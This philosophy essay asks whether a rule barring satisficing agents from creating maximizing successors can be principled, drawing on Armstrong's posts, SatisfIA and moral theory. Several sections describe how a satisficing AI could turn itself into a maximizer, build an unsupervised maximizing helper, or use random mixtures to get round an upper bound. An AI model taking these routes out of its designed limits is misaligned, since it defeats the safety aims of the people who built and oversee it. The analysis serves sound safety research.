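# Can a Ban on Creating Maximizing Successors Be Principled?

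## Why would an agent that does not maximize build one that does?

Moral philosophers and AI researchers both study agents that may settle for less than the best available result. One such agent, a *satisficer*, accepts any act whose expected value reaches a set threshold. An act's expected value is the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. A *maximizer* always chooses the available act with the highest expected value by some fixed measure. If both have to raise money for a clinic, the maximizer looks for the plan that is expected to raise the most. A satisficer with a threshold of $10,000 may adopt any plan it expects to raise that much, even if it knows of a better one.

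In ethics, satisficing is the view that any act with good enough consequences is right. *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!* (2023) examines versions of this view. Like several other moral theories, the view contains an *option* (also called a "prerogative"), which is a moral permission to do less than the best. Someone who has an option may spend Saturday at home even if a day of volunteering would do more good. Many moral theories also contain *constraints*, which are moral prohibitions on acts even when those acts would have the best results. For example, a constraint against theft forbids stealing from a miser to fund a hospital.

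AI researchers study satisficers because they are concerned about safety. SatisfIA, a research project on AI agents that pursue goals without maximizing, is motivated by the worry that nobody may be able to specify an objective that a powerful system could safely maximize. If the objective leaves something out, a maximizer will sacrifice it for any gain in what the objective includes. An agent that stops at "good enough" should do less damage with the same faulty objective.

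But building another agent is also an act, so a satisficer may do it if it scores high enough to meet the threshold. A *successor* is an agent that another agent builds, trains or turns itself into, and that then acts on its own aims. The definition of a satisficer doesn't rule out a successor that maximizes. One remedy is to add *the ban*, a rule that forbids an agent that need not maximize to create a successor that does. The obvious objection is that the ban is *ad hoc*, meaning that its defenders add it only to block an unwelcome result and nothing else in the theory supports it. To answer this objection, they need a *ground*, a reason that explains why the ban holds. What a ground must explain depends on how an agent that need not maximize comes to create a maximizer.

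In a loose sense every agent is a maximizer, because for any act one can invent a function afterwards that the act maximizes. SatisfIA therefore counts an agent as a maximizer only if its decision procedure takes in a function and searches for the act that scores highest on it. The phrase "by some fixed measure" has that stricter sense here.

### Armstrong's inequality

The AI researcher Stuart Armstrong set out the problem in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong. Let U be the measure that a satisficer's threshold applies to, and let E stand for expected value. Armstrong's starting point is an inequality:

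E(U, if an agent A exists that maximizes U) ≥ E(U, if an agent A exists that satisfices U)

We can see why it holds by changing only A's rule of choice and keeping its abilities, information and situation fixed. At each decision, the maximizer takes the act with the highest expected U. The satisficer sometimes takes the same act and sometimes a lesser one that is still good enough, but never a better one, because there is none. So expected U is at least as high in a world with the maximizer as in one with the satisficer. One reader objected that a satisficer might do well with cautious strategies that a maximizer would pass over. Armstrong replied that the satisficer can be more averse to risk, and that this is exactly what makes it worse at raising expected U.

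Armstrong allows an exception for cases where other agents penalize an agent specifically for being a maximizer. The exception does not cover a commenter's suggestion that a satisficer would provoke less opposition by making modest demands, because a maximizer would make the same demands wherever they had the highest expected U. The inequality fails only if others react to how the agent decides rather than to what it does, for example by shutting down every maximizer they can identify.

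Suppose a strategy S would bring the satisficer to its threshold. The satisficer could carry out S, or it could turn itself into a maximizer of U, which would carry out S or something better. By the inequality, converting has at least as high an expected U as S, so it also reaches the threshold. S may be long and complicated, and converting may be simple for a program that can rewrite its own code. In that case, converting is the easier way to reach the threshold. Armstrong concludes that people should assume satisficers are as dangerous as maximizers unless the satisficers have "exceedingly well programmed criteria" that rule out every variant of this move. These criteria are an early sketch of the ban, and the danger is the only reason Armstrong gives for them.

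The title overstates the argument. A satisficer has no preference among acts that reach its threshold, so the inequality shows only that conversion is acceptable to it. The reason to choose conversion comes from the separate premise about ease, which is not part of the definition of a satisficer. Ease matters only if the agent tries simple plans before complicated ones, or if planning has some downside for it. A commenter on the 2011 post similarly objected that a satisficing agent is not well defined until someone specifies what it does when two acts both suffice. Maximizers can face ties too, but an exact tie for first place is rare in the real world, whereas a satisficer faces a tie whenever two plans are good enough.

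Armstrong's later post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers* (2017), formalizes the permissive version of the point. Let c be the threshold, and let g be a function that equals 0 for expected values below c and 1 for expected values of c or more. A satisficer in effect maximizes g(E(U)). Suppose E(U) is higher under policy p than under policy q. A maximizer of U must choose p. Since g never decreases, g(E(U)) is at least as high under p as under q, so a satisficer may choose p as well. Unlike the maximizer, it may also choose q if q reaches c. Maximizing is therefore always a permitted way to satisfice, provided that the threshold can be reached.

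### A game show

In one kind of situation, only conversion works. In his post, Armstrong credits a commenter, BruceyB, with this example. Sally, a satisficer with a target of 9 paperclips, goes on a game show that opens with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she turns those down she gets 10.

Before the toss, Sally works out that if she wins, she will take the offer of 9 because it meets her target. Her expected payoff as a satisficer is therefore ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is below her target of 9. A maximizer in her place would refuse the first offer and take the 10, which gives an expected payoff of ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9. Sally therefore meets her target in expectation if she rewrites herself as a maximizer before the show.

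The example assumes that Sally takes the first prize that is good enough, but it still works if she sometimes waits. Let k be the probability that she accepts the 9 when the host offers it. Her expectation before the toss is then 9 − k/2, which is below 9 for any k above zero. The example is more sensitive to the target. If the target is 8.5 or less, Sally has no need to change, and if it is above 9, no change would help her. She has to convert only if the target is above 8.5 and no higher than 9, and BruceyB's target of 9 is the most that anyone could expect from the show.

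Sally's trouble is that she judges each move as it comes. One reader pointed out that a satisficer could instead be "updateless", meaning that it chooses a whole strategy in advance and keeps to it. Sally would then plan to refuse the first offer and have no reason to rewrite anything. Armstrong accepted the point but drew a more pessimistic conclusion, that a satisficer that plans in this way already behaves as a maximizer in many situations. It might even convert as a precaution if it were not sure that it could work out all the right strategies beforehand. Another commenter replied that the resemblance holds only where the threshold is hard to reach. Where several strategies suffice, the planner can still pick among them by whatever rule it used before, so it is less like a maximizer than Armstrong suggested. This reply seems right, and it means that how much a satisficer is pushed toward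 maximizing depends on how ambitious its threshold is compared with what it can do without help.

### Agents that might stay as they are

Several readers asked why a satisficer that already expects to reach its threshold would become a maximizer. The reply was that becoming a maximizer would by itself satisfy the agent's requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not, since an agent that could satisfy its requirement just by staying as it is would never get anything done. This reply works for an agent that has not yet found an adequate plan. The objection is right that an agent with such a plan has no reason to convert, but the agent also has no reason not to. Also requiring that expected U never again drop below the threshold does not help, because the agent could comply by blinding itself or switching itself off, so that no new information would arrive to lower its expectation.

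Another objection is that the argument rests on an odd picture of satisficing. Armstrong's satisficer applies its threshold to the expected number of paperclips. If its target is 9, it is satisfied by a 90% chance that it has made ten, since 0.9 × 10 = 9. As one commenter noted, it would also accept a gamble with a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ paperclips and otherwise nothing, because the expected number is 10, though hardly anyone would call that settling for enough. A more natural satisficer would cap the value of each outcome at 9 paperclips before taking the expectation. It would value the gamble at almost nothing and just make nine paperclips. An ordinary paperclip maximizer would be a poor replacement for it, because the maximizer would take the gamble.

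So the capped agent has no reason to become an ordinary paperclip maximizer, but it already maximizes the capped measure. It has no use for a tenth paperclip, but it keeps raising the probability that it has nine, and Armstrong imagines it obsessively counting the ones it has made. It could also hand its work to a successor that maximizes the same capped measure and lose nothing. Armstrong summarized the exchange by saying that satisficers in one sense of the word tend to become maximizers and satisficers in the other sense already are maximizers, which left only the meaning of the word in dispute.

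An agent is less likely to turn itself into a maximizer if its target has a ceiling as well as a threshold. Armstrong's *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017) describes a *doubly bounded satisficer*, which acts to keep the expected value of a utility function U between a lower limit q and an upper limit r. In general it will not turn itself into a maximizer of U, because a maximizer might push expected U above r.

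The companion post, *Agents that don’t become maximisers*, gives a small example of how strangely such an agent can behave. Three acts are worth 0, 5 and 10, and the agent must keep its expected value between 4 and 6. Chance removes one act, and the agent chooses between the other two. Suppose it has to settle its policy beforehand. If it always takes the higher, it gets 5, 10 or 10 depending on the act removed, an average of about 8.3. If it always takes the lower, it averages about 1.7. If it takes the 5 whenever it can, it averages 6.7 or 3.3, depending on what it does when the 5 is missing. No strict ranking of the three acts gives an average inside the limits. Choosing at random averages exactly 5, and so does a circular policy that picks 0 over 5, 5 over 10, and 10 over 0. No maximizer that ranks the three acts strictly would follow either policy.

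The doubly bounded design is a counterexample to the claim that every agent able to rewrite itself will end up maximizing its own measure, but it is a weak safety device. When there is no uncertainty, the agent can turn itself into a maximizer of a new measure that equals 1 when U lies between the limits and 0 otherwise. It would still be a maximizer under the definition above, though it would not push U as high as possible. Armstrong also points out a more serious problem. The upper limit rules out an extreme plan on its own but permits a random mixture of an extreme plan and a useless one, because the two can average out to something moderate. A commenter suggested limiting the variance of U as well as its expectation, which would at least exclude the crudest mixtures.

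### Helpers that keep running

One commenter on the 2011 post thought that conversion was the wrong thing to worry about. The commenter wrote that a simple and effective way to reach a threshold is fairly often to construct "a maximising resource-gathering minion", which may carry on unsupervised once the satisficer has what it needs. This seems the likelier danger, and it requires less than Armstrong's argument does, because the satisficer need not rewrite itself or have a target that only a maximizer could reach. The satisficer still stops at its own threshold, but the helper has none and keeps going. Switching the helper off would be a further act, and a satisficer that has already reached its target has no more reason to do that than to do anything else.

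So preventing an agent from modifying its own code is not enough. Another commenter pointed out that a satisficer that cannot modify itself can still build a maximizer. It might also build a paperclip factory that copies itself, which would be very dangerous despite being nowhere near a maximizer. The reply was that a rule against unleashing or becoming "a maximiser or something similar" is very tricky to code, partly because the boundary between an agent and its subagents is hard to define.

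The SatisfIA researchers ran into the same gap. Their working hypothesis is that no advanced AI agent should maximize any function of the state of the world. In a footnote, they concede that an agent might "outsource" the maximizing or otherwise cause others to do it. They name a rule that would close the gap, "do not cause maximization by other agents", but set it aside as beyond the project's scope. Their rule is broader than the ban, since one agent can cause another to maximize without creating it.

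AI developers now use AI systems to build the next versions of those systems, as the AI company Anthropic reported in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Anthropic's model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading here means completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises.

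### The flood case

A river has flooded a town, and a relief agent has the job of getting aid to the people cut off. The agent is a satisficer with a threshold of 50 on a scale that measures only aid delivered. It has an option, meaning it need not do the most good it can. It also has a constraint against seizing private boats, even to deliver more aid.

The relief agent has three options. If it idles, other rescuers will still deliver some aid, and the expected value is 30. If it does the relief work itself, the expected value is 60. If it builds a successor that maximizes aid delivered, the expected value is 100, but the agent knows that the successor will seize private boats to do it. The owners' loss does not lower the 100, because the scale counts only aid.

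Idling falls short of the threshold. Doing the relief work and building the successor both reach it, so the agent does not need the successor, but the threshold gives it no reason to prefer doing the work itself. At a threshold of 70, only building the successor is enough. If building the successor is easier than doing the relief work, an agent that tries easier plans first will build it at either threshold. An upper limit would not rule out building the successor. A doubly bounded relief agent with limits of 50 and 70 could not build it outright, because 100 exceeds its upper limit. But it could toss a coin, build on heads and idle on tails, for an expected value of ½ × 100 + ½ × 30 = 65, which is within its limits.

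The constraint does not obviously settle the question either. It forbids the relief agent from seizing boats, and the agent would not seize any by building the successor. It would be *enabling* a result, which means making it possible for another agent or process to bring that result about.

The successor in this story is troubling both because it maximizes and because it does what its maker is not allowed to do. Three variants of the story separate these two features or change the relief agent's role in the outcome.

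- **The constrained maximizer.** The successor maximizes aid delivered, but only among acts that its maker's constraints allow. It leaves the boats alone, and the expected value is 90.
- **The unconstrained satisficer.** The successor stops once it has delivered aid worth 70, but it will seize boats to get there.
- **The published design.** The relief agent builds nothing. It publishes the design of the original successor, the maximizer that seizes boats, and leaves it to others to build.

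| What the relief agent does | Expected value | Does a successor maximize? | Does a successor seize boats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idles | 30 | No successor | No successor |
| Does the work itself | 60 | No successor | No successor |
| Builds the original successor | 100 | Yes | Yes |
| Builds the constrained maximizer | 90 | Yes | No |
| Builds the unconstrained satisficer | 70 | No | Yes |
| Publishes the design | Depends on who builds it | Yes, if someone builds it | Yes, if someone builds it |

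Read literally, the ban forbids the constrained maximizer, which takes nobody's boat, but permits the unconstrained satisficer, which takes someone's. It covers the published design only if an agent that writes a design and gives it away counts as creating what other people build from it.

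## Does permission not to maximize already forbid building a maximizer?

An option concerns what an agent need not do. In the flood case, building the successor that seizes boats is worth the most on the aid scale, so the relief agent's option means that it need not build that successor, whereas the ban forbids building it. Permission not to build leaves open whether building is wrong, just as permission to skip a meeting doesn't make it wrong to attend. To get from the permission to the ban, we need a further premise that counts against building.

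Some theory that contains options may also supply this premise. Moral theories derive options in different ways, so it is worth applying the main ones to the flood case. Most would count the boat owners' losses in an act's overall value. For simplicity, suppose that these losses are real but too small to change the figures.

### Doing enough

The philosopher Michael Slote proposed replacing the duty to do the most good with a duty to do enough. His theory permits building the successor, because doing so reaches the relief agent's threshold of 50 and violates no other requirement of the theory.

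"Enough" can also depend on what the agent could achieve. Hurka (2014), in *Satisficing and Substantive Values*, distinguishes absolute-level satisficing, where an outcome must reach a fixed level of goodness, from comparative satisficing, where it must be reasonably close to the best outcome the agent could bring about. Comparative satisficing is worse for the ban because it can require the agent to build the successor. In one version, from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, an agent must make at least two-thirds of the largest improvement it can. The relief agent can raise the value from 30 to 100, an improvement of 70. Two-thirds of that is about 47, so the agent has to reach about 77. It would reach only 60 by doing the work itself, so it has to build the successor. The standard also rises with the successor's power, because a more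 capable successor makes a larger improvement possible. If the agent could build a very powerful successor, nothing else it could do would meet the standard.

Satisficing can also be a rule for deciding when to stop looking, as Schmidtz (1992) understands it in *Rationality within Reason*. A satisficer in a cafeteria takes the first meal that is nutritious and tasty enough and ignores the rest of the line. This makes sense when searching takes time the person needs for other goals. But if the alternatives are already laid out and ranked, Schmidtz finds it hard to see the point of choosing a worse one. The relief agent is in that position, because it knows what each of its three acts is worth. A stopping rule could explain why an agent never thought of building a successor, but it gives the agent no reason to reject one it has already thought of.

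### Scheffler's multiplier

Slote's threshold ignores how much an act requires the agent to sacrifice. Scheffler's *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982) makes that sacrifice central. Consequentialism, in the form Scheffler discusses, requires each agent to bring about the best available outcome, judged impartially. Scheffler objects that people care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impartial value. Scheffler therefore gives each agent an "agent-centred prerogative", which permits it to count its own interests up to M times as heavily as anyone else's.

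Let L be what other people lose if the agent does a lesser act instead of a better one, and let c be what the better act would cost the agent. The agent may do the lesser act if

L ≤ M × c

and this holds for every better act it could do instead. Suppose that building the successor would cost the relief agent 10 more than doing the work itself, and that M is 5. If the agent doesn't build, the people cut off by the flood lose 40. Since 5 × 10 = 50, which is more than 40, the agent may do the work itself. But it may also build. Scheffler's theory always permits the best act, and building is still best after we subtract its cost to the agent, with 90 against 60.

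If M is 3, the weighted cost is only 30, and the agent has to build. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) replaces Scheffler's fixed proportion with a different way of weighing costs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes versions that give an agent's own good more weight the more the agent stands to lose. These changes affect when an agent may decline to do the best act, but none of them makes the best act wrong.

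Building the successor might count as *supererogatory*, meaning good but beyond what duty requires. On one definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supererogation* (2002), a supererogatory act is better than some permissible alternative and at least as good as every permissible alternative that requires no greater sacrifice from the agent. Building the successor meets both conditions when M is 5, so the ban would forbid an act that, on Scheffler's theory, goes beyond duty.

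### Reasons that only permit

Another group of theories explains options by distinguishing two roles a reason can play. In the philosopher Joshua Gert's terms, a *requiring* reason for an act tends to make the act obligatory, while a *justifying* reason only tends to make it permissible. The extra 40 units of aid give the relief agent a requiring reason to build. If its own loss of 10 gives it a justifying reason of strength 50 not to build, the agent may decline. But a justifying reason not to build cannot make building wrong, however strong it is, because only a requiring reason against building could do that.

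Douglas Portmore's early theory ranks acts twice. One ranking uses only moral reasons, which for Portmore concern other people's good, and the other uses all the agent's reasons, including those about its own good. An act is morally permissible if it comes first in either ranking. Leaving idling aside, building comes first in the moral ranking, with 100 against 60 for doing the work itself. If the agent's sacrifice again has a weight of 50, building drops to 50 in the other ranking and doing the work itself comes first with 60. Both acts are therefore morally permissible, though the agent has more reason overall to do the work itself. Critics object that this makes heroic acts irrational, and Portmore later revised the theory so that most such acts are rational as well.

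A simpler theory comes closest to a prohibition. It treats the agent's own cost as a requiring reason and weighs it directly against other people's good. The relief agent's weighted cost is 50 and the good to others is 40, so the agent must not build. The factor that elsewhere produces an option can therefore also produce a prohibition, but this prohibition protects the builder from a sacrifice and has nothing to do with maximizing or with boats. If building cost the agent 7 instead of 10, the weighted cost would be 35 and the agent would have to build. Derek Parfit, who defended a theory of this type, held that such reasons have no precise weights, so either act is permissible when they are roughly balanced. That would make the prohibition even rarer.

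### What a constraint leaves open

So far the relief agent has had to consider only the good it can do and what it would have to give up to do so. Many theories add constraints, but a constraint against seizing boats doesn't by itself forbid the agent from building a successor that will seize them. The ban is meant to forbid building such a successor.

The gap matters more in a theory that has constraints but no options. W. D. Ross, an early twentieth-century British philosopher, held that people have duties not to kill, lie or break promises, and that they must do the most good they can without violating these duties. An agent that follows a theory like Ross's, with an added duty not to seize boats, has to build the successor if building it breaks no constraint.

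An option not to maximize therefore helps defenders of the ban by removing a duty that would otherwise conflict with it. An agent can then obey the ban without failing to give aid that it owes. But the option is not itself a reason for the ban.

### Harm and sabotage

Critics of options have found similar gaps before. Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, points out that Scheffler's prerogative permits agents to do harm as well as to allow it. Most people think that nobody has to pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. For the prerogative to permit refusing, M must be large enough that $10,000 multiplied by M outweighs a death. But the same M would also permit a nephew to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the formula counts the size of a loss but not who causes it. A constraint against harming would forbid the killing, but Scheffler's theory has no constraints.

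In an essay added to the revised edition of the book, Scheffler replies that the two sacrifices are not equal. Money from a murder comes with fear, shame and the risk of prison, so giving it up is a smaller sacrifice for the nephew than giving up savings he already has. This reply is weaker if the nephew has no scruples and expects to get away with the murder. Scheffler adds that if people routinely killed for their own projects, the results would be catastrophic, whereas the results of people keeping their savings are only as bad as the world we know. But the prerogative applies to one act at a time, and no single murder has those results. Scheffler suggests that the theory could be applied to general rules instead, though it would still need a way to balance the agent's interests against everyone else's at that level.

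Scheffler also suggests a "no-harm" prerogative, which lets agents favour themselves only if they don't harm anyone in pursuit of ends that are less than the best. It would forbid the nephew's murder, but it still permits harm that produces the best outcome, which has an odd result in the flood case. Suppose building a successor that seizes boats counts as harming their owners, and the relief agent can do the work itself (60), build the unconstrained satisficer (70) or build the original maximizer (100). The agent may do the work itself, because that harms nobody and M is 5. It may also build the maximizer, because that is the best act. But it must not build the satisficer, because that would harm the owners for a result that is less than the best. The ban, by contrast, permits building the satisficer and forbids building the maximizer.

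Ben Bradley raised a comparable objection to satisficing consequentialism in 2006. Every version he considered allows an agent to prevent a better outcome as long as what remains is good enough. For example, suppose other rescuers are about to deliver aid worth 80 without the relief agent's help. With a threshold of 50, the agent may sabotage them so that they deliver only 50, even if it gains nothing. Some satisficers try to rule this out by making the permission depend on the agent's sacrifice, but Bradley argues that their versions fail too.

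In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell (2019) answers with a version of satisficing that limits how much willpower morality can demand, and uses a separate theory of blameworthiness to set the limit. The agent has to do the best it can within that limit, so sabotaging the rescuers is wrong if leaving them alone falls within it. But this requirement also works against the ban, because the agent has to build the successor if doing so falls within the limit and no other act within it does more good.

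In both objections, a theory limits what an agent must do for other people but not what the agent may do to them. The ban's defenders face a harder case. The murder and the sabotage make things worse overall, so a theory can forbid them and still permit every act that has the best outcome, but in the flood case, building the successor has the best outcome.

They also can't defend the ban just by pointing out that it keeps the boats safe. Scheffler won't accept the no-harm prerogative merely because it avoids Kagan's result, so he looks for an independent reason. One candidate is that rules against harming are easier to teach, absorb and obey than requirements to prevent harm. Scheffler thinks this argument has considerable force, but notes that it doesn't support forbidding harm that has the best outcome.

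### An agent with nothing to lose

The calculations above set c, the relief agent's own loss from building the successor, at 10. A human rescuer might end up exhausted or miss a wedding, but it is less clear what an artificial agent whose only task is to deliver aid would lose. If it has no interests or projects of its own, c is 0, and so is M × c for any multiplier M. It must then choose the act that does the most good, which is building the successor.

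The other theories that depend on what the agent sacrifices give the same result. Portmore's two rankings become one, and in Gert's terms the agent has no sacrifice to justify declining. If the agent never has to struggle to make itself act, Chappell's limit doesn't restrict it either. Slote's threshold still works because it never depended on sacrifice, but it becomes hard to say why morality should let this agent stop at 50. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many people who find consequentialism too demanding object mainly to what it makes the agent sacrifice.

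Philosophers have other explanations of options, but these don't clearly extend to such an agent. Scheffler's begins with the personal point of view, from which people care about their own commitments more than an impartial observer would. Kagan doubts that this justifies options even for human beings, because it may explain why people often fail to do what is best, but not why morality should excuse them. He suggests two ways to strengthen the argument. Perhaps a demand that people can't bring themselves to meet is not a genuine requirement, or perhaps commitments and close relationships are valuable enough for morality to leave room for them. Neither justifies options for an agent with no competing motives or relationships.

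Another explanation appeals to autonomy, the freedom to choose among many permissible ways to live. A person may choose one career over another that would benefit others slightly more, even if both would be equally pleasant. An agent that only delivers aid has no such life to plan. Some philosophers argue instead that people would matter only as means if they always had to do what was best for everyone. That argument would cover an artificial agent if the agent mattered for its own sake, but being a satisficer doesn't show that it does. Explanations that appeal to rights raise a separate question, because one agent's rights can restrict what others may do.

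The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about whether a government can go beyond its duty, because a government is an impersonal institution and it is hard to see how it could sacrifice its own interests for anyone. The relief agent, as described, has no interests to sacrifice either.

The agent might still have an option on someone else's behalf. Suppose a relief organization runs the agent, and building the successor would leave the organization's staff worse off by 10. If the agent may give the staff's interests the same extra weight that the staff themselves could, it may decline to build. But this option comes from the staff's lives and projects, and it only permits the agent to decline, without forbidding it to build.

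If the agent has no option of either kind, morality requires it to deliver the extra 40 units of aid unless something forbids the means, even though its design allows it to stop at 50. The ban would then have to work as a constraint, backed by a reason strong enough to override a duty to help. The reasons for options can't provide that backing, because they concern what morality can fairly require of an agent. The reason for designing an agent to satisfice could, because the worry about maximizing a faulty measure applies just as much to a successor that maximizes the same measure.

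## What makes a moral prohibition principled rather than ad hoc?

In everyday English, an ad hoc measure is one adopted for a particular purpose. The ban is ad hoc in that sense, but so are the fire regulations a city passes after a fire. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* points out about science, the everyday sense concerns a person's motive for proposing a hypothesis, not its content. When critics call the ban ad hoc, they mean that the rule itself is defective. Philosophers of science have offered several accounts of this defect, mostly by studying how scientists rescue theories that fail a test.

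### Rescuing a theory

The best-known example comes from nineteenth-century physics, when physicists believed that light and the Earth both move through a medium called the ether. Albert Michelson and Edward Morley sent out two beams of light at right angles and expected the Earth's motion to delay one of them, but the beams always arrived together. Hendrik Lorentz and George FitzGerald saved the ether by proposing that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to cancel the delay.

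Popper's *Falsifiability* (1959), a chapter of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, treats this contraction hypothesis as an unsatisfactory rescue. Popper accepts an addition to a theory only if it makes the theory more testable, so that it rules out more than before. He thought the contraction hypothesis had no new testable consequences. Adolf Grünbaum showed that it did have one, which a later experiment refuted, and Popper conceded the point. But physicists, including Lorentz, had found the hypothesis artificial all along, so a lack of testable consequences can't be what bothered them.

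In *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, Lakatos (1978) separated three complaints that "ad hoc" can express. A hypothesis may predict nothing new. It may make new predictions that all go unconfirmed. Or it may predict successfully and still be arbitrary, because it doesn't come from the research programme's own plan for extending its theory and handling anomalies. His example of the third is Max Planck's formula for the radiation of hot bodies. The ban does have a new consequence, since it forbids the constrained maximizer in the flood case. But that verdict looks doubtful, because the constrained maximizer takes nobody's boat. The ban also doesn't follow from anything in the idea of satisficing.

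Jarrett Leplin argued in 1975 that calling a hypothesis ad hoc is a criticism of the theory behind it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia's summary, an ad hoc hypothesis in Leplin's sense has little support of any kind and hides a deep fault that only a substantial revision would remove. A critic of satisficing could say this about the ban. The threshold that permits the relief agent to build the successor also permits it to sabotage other rescuers. Both are permitted because a threshold on results ignores how the agent achieves them, and a separate rule against each would not correct that fault.

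*A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses* (Schindler 2018) gives the most useful account here. Suppose a scientist adds a hypothesis H to a theory T to accommodate some data. On Schindler's definition, H is ad hoc if the data support it but neither T nor accepted background theories give good reason to believe H rather than its denial. The reason has to come from a theory with its own evidence, since otherwise any invented theory would do.

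For example, Mercury and Venus never appear far from the Sun. Ptolemaic astronomers, who put the Earth at the centre, had each planet move on a small circle whose centre travels around the Earth. To keep Mercury and Venus near the Sun, they stipulated that the centres of those planets' circles stay on the line between the Earth and the Sun. Nothing else in their astronomy gave them a reason to think so. In Copernicus's system, both planets orbit the Sun inside the Earth's orbit, so they can't appear far from it.

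An ad hoc hypothesis remains ad hoc even when it fits more evidence. A creationist who explains one fossil as God's test of our faith can explain every later fossil in the same way. A hypothesis can also be supported only by the observations it was introduced to explain and still not be ad hoc. In 1845 and 1846, John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier each proposed an unseen planet to account for irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The irregularities were their only evidence, but Schindler finds no sign that astronomers thought the proposal ad hoc. Newton's mechanics gave them good reason to expect another planet, and observers found Neptune in 1846.

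Lorentz seems to have understood the charge as Schindler does. He answered it by suggesting that the forces between molecules pass through the ether as electric forces do, which would make it natural for moving objects to shrink. But he admitted he had no real reason to extend his theory of electric forces this way, so his answer only partly succeeded.

An ad hoc hypothesis may still be true. To fit the radiation data, Planck introduced the idea that energy comes in discrete amounts, and physicists then spent decades looking for reasons for it. Schindler concludes that scientists may use an ad hoc hypothesis when they have nothing better, though they should keep looking. Boudry notes that the philosopher Larry Laudan went further and suggested that room for ad hoc moves can count in a theory's favour. So even if the ban is ad hoc, building a maximizing successor may be wrong for reasons the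 ban's defenders don't know.

### From predictions to verdicts

Schindler's definition covers hypotheses that save a theory from conflicting data, but the ban is meant to keep a moral theory from permitting something unwelcome. Smid (2022), in *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions*, argues that "ad hoc" means the same in philosophy as in physics and defines it for both. On this definition, a solution is ad hoc if it doesn't explain how the problem arose, or if no good explanation supports the solution, provided it is reasonable to demand both explanations.

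Smid's main example is the theory that all bread nourishes. At least five people died after eating bread in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit. We could save the theory by making an exception for that village's bread. The exception is true, because the bread didn't nourish, but it leaves the deaths unexplained. It is better to say that the bread contained ergot, which is a poison, because we already accept that poisoned food doesn't nourish.

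The ban, stated as "Any act that reaches the threshold is permissible, except creating a maximizer," resembles the exception for one village. If we add that a maximizer will sacrifice anything its measure leaves out, we have identified the cause of the harm, like the ergot in the bread. To justify the ban, we still need a general principle that we already have reason to accept and that explains why an agent must not create such a thing.

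Moral principles imply verdicts on cases, much as scientific theories make predictions. Makin (2012) criticizes philosophers for proposing a general rule, treating it as confirmed when it matches their intuitions about particular cases, and then using it to overturn intuitions that don't fit. The parallel with science is weak in one respect, because an astronomer may find no planet where a theory predicts one, whereas a philosopher who wants a rule to succeed also supplies the intuitions that test it. A match between rule and intuition is therefore weaker evidence than a successful prediction, and it matters more whether anything explains the rule.

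### Doing and allowing harm

*Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*, an essay on LessWrong, illustrates the familiar moral distinction between doing and allowing harm with two cases in which Maria must choose between her own life and Wilfred's. In the first, she can save either herself or Wilfred, and saving herself seems permissible. In the second, she can survive only by running Wilfred over, and that seems wrong. Many philosophers hope to explain such pairs by showing that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it.

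Without a rationale, the distinction labels the two cases but doesn't explain why the difference matters. It also helps little when we can't tell which label applies. Suppose Maria has lent Wilfred her oxygen tank in a burning building and now takes it back to save herself. She does something that leads to Wilfred's death, but she also merely stops helping him.

One rationale that philosophers have proposed is that people have authority over their own bodies and belongings, so others need their permission to use or destroy them. Running Wilfred over destroys his body, while saving oneself instead of him takes nothing that is his. Maria may take back the tank because it is hers, but she could not take one that belonged to Wilfred. The same rationale explains why theft is wrong and why consent matters. Taken strictly, it also forbids borrowing a stranger's boat without permission to save a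 hundred people, which its defenders may not like. Consequences like these let us argue about whether the rationale is right, which we couldn't do with only a label.

*The limits of morality* (Kagan, 1989) argues that nobody can defend a coherent constraint against harming. In an earlier essay on whether consequentialism demands too much, Kagan argued that intuitions in favour of a moral feature don't adequately justify it, and that any justification must fit its defenders' other beliefs. Kagan applied this standard to options, and we can accept it even if we reject the conclusion about constraints.

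David Heyd defends limits on duty partly by proposing that morality secures only the minimum a society needs to survive. On this view, nobody would have to save a stranger's life even when it required no sacrifice, because society would survive without such rescues. Heyd could add a modest duty to help, but Kagan calls that addition ad hoc. The idea of a minimum gives no reason for the added duty, just as permission to do less than the best gives no reason for the ban.

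### Four tests for a ground

A ground for the ban should have support apart from the wish to block maximizing successors. This is the *independence* test. Smid discusses a similar condition that Igor Douven proposed for a paradox about knowledge. The paradox threatens the principle that every truth can be known, and one way out is to exempt the truths that cause trouble. Douven accepts such an exemption only if there is another reason for it and that reason helps explain something about the concepts involved, such as knowledge. By the same standard, a ground for the ban should help explain something about creating an agent, or about the options and constraints of the agent that creates it. More examples of harmful maximizing successors would not meet this standard.

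A well-supported ground may still support a different rule. The *scope* test is whether the ground forbids what the ban forbids, and the three variants of the flood case make this easy to check. Suppose the ground is that nobody should build something that will seize boats. It forbids the unconstrained satisficer and allows the constrained maximizer, whereas the ban does the reverse. The published-design variant shows whether a ground also applies to an agent that helps others build the successor. If a ground fails the scope test, defenders can revise the ban to match the ground. The ground would supply the reason for the revision, so it would not be another patch.

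The *options* test is whether the ground, applied consistently, preserves the agent's own options. Kagan criticizes several defences of options for proving too much. Thomas Nagel, for example, holds that people may pursue their own projects because their personal reasons can outweigh the reasons to promote the general good. But if the personal reasons are weightier, it is hard to see why people may also choose to sacrifice their projects for the general good. A ground for the ban can also prove too much. Suppose the relief agent has to minimize the chance that anyone loses a boat. This requirement forbids building the successor, but it may also require the agent to spend every spare hour guarding boats. The agent would then have to maximize the safety of boats and would lose its permission to do less than the best.

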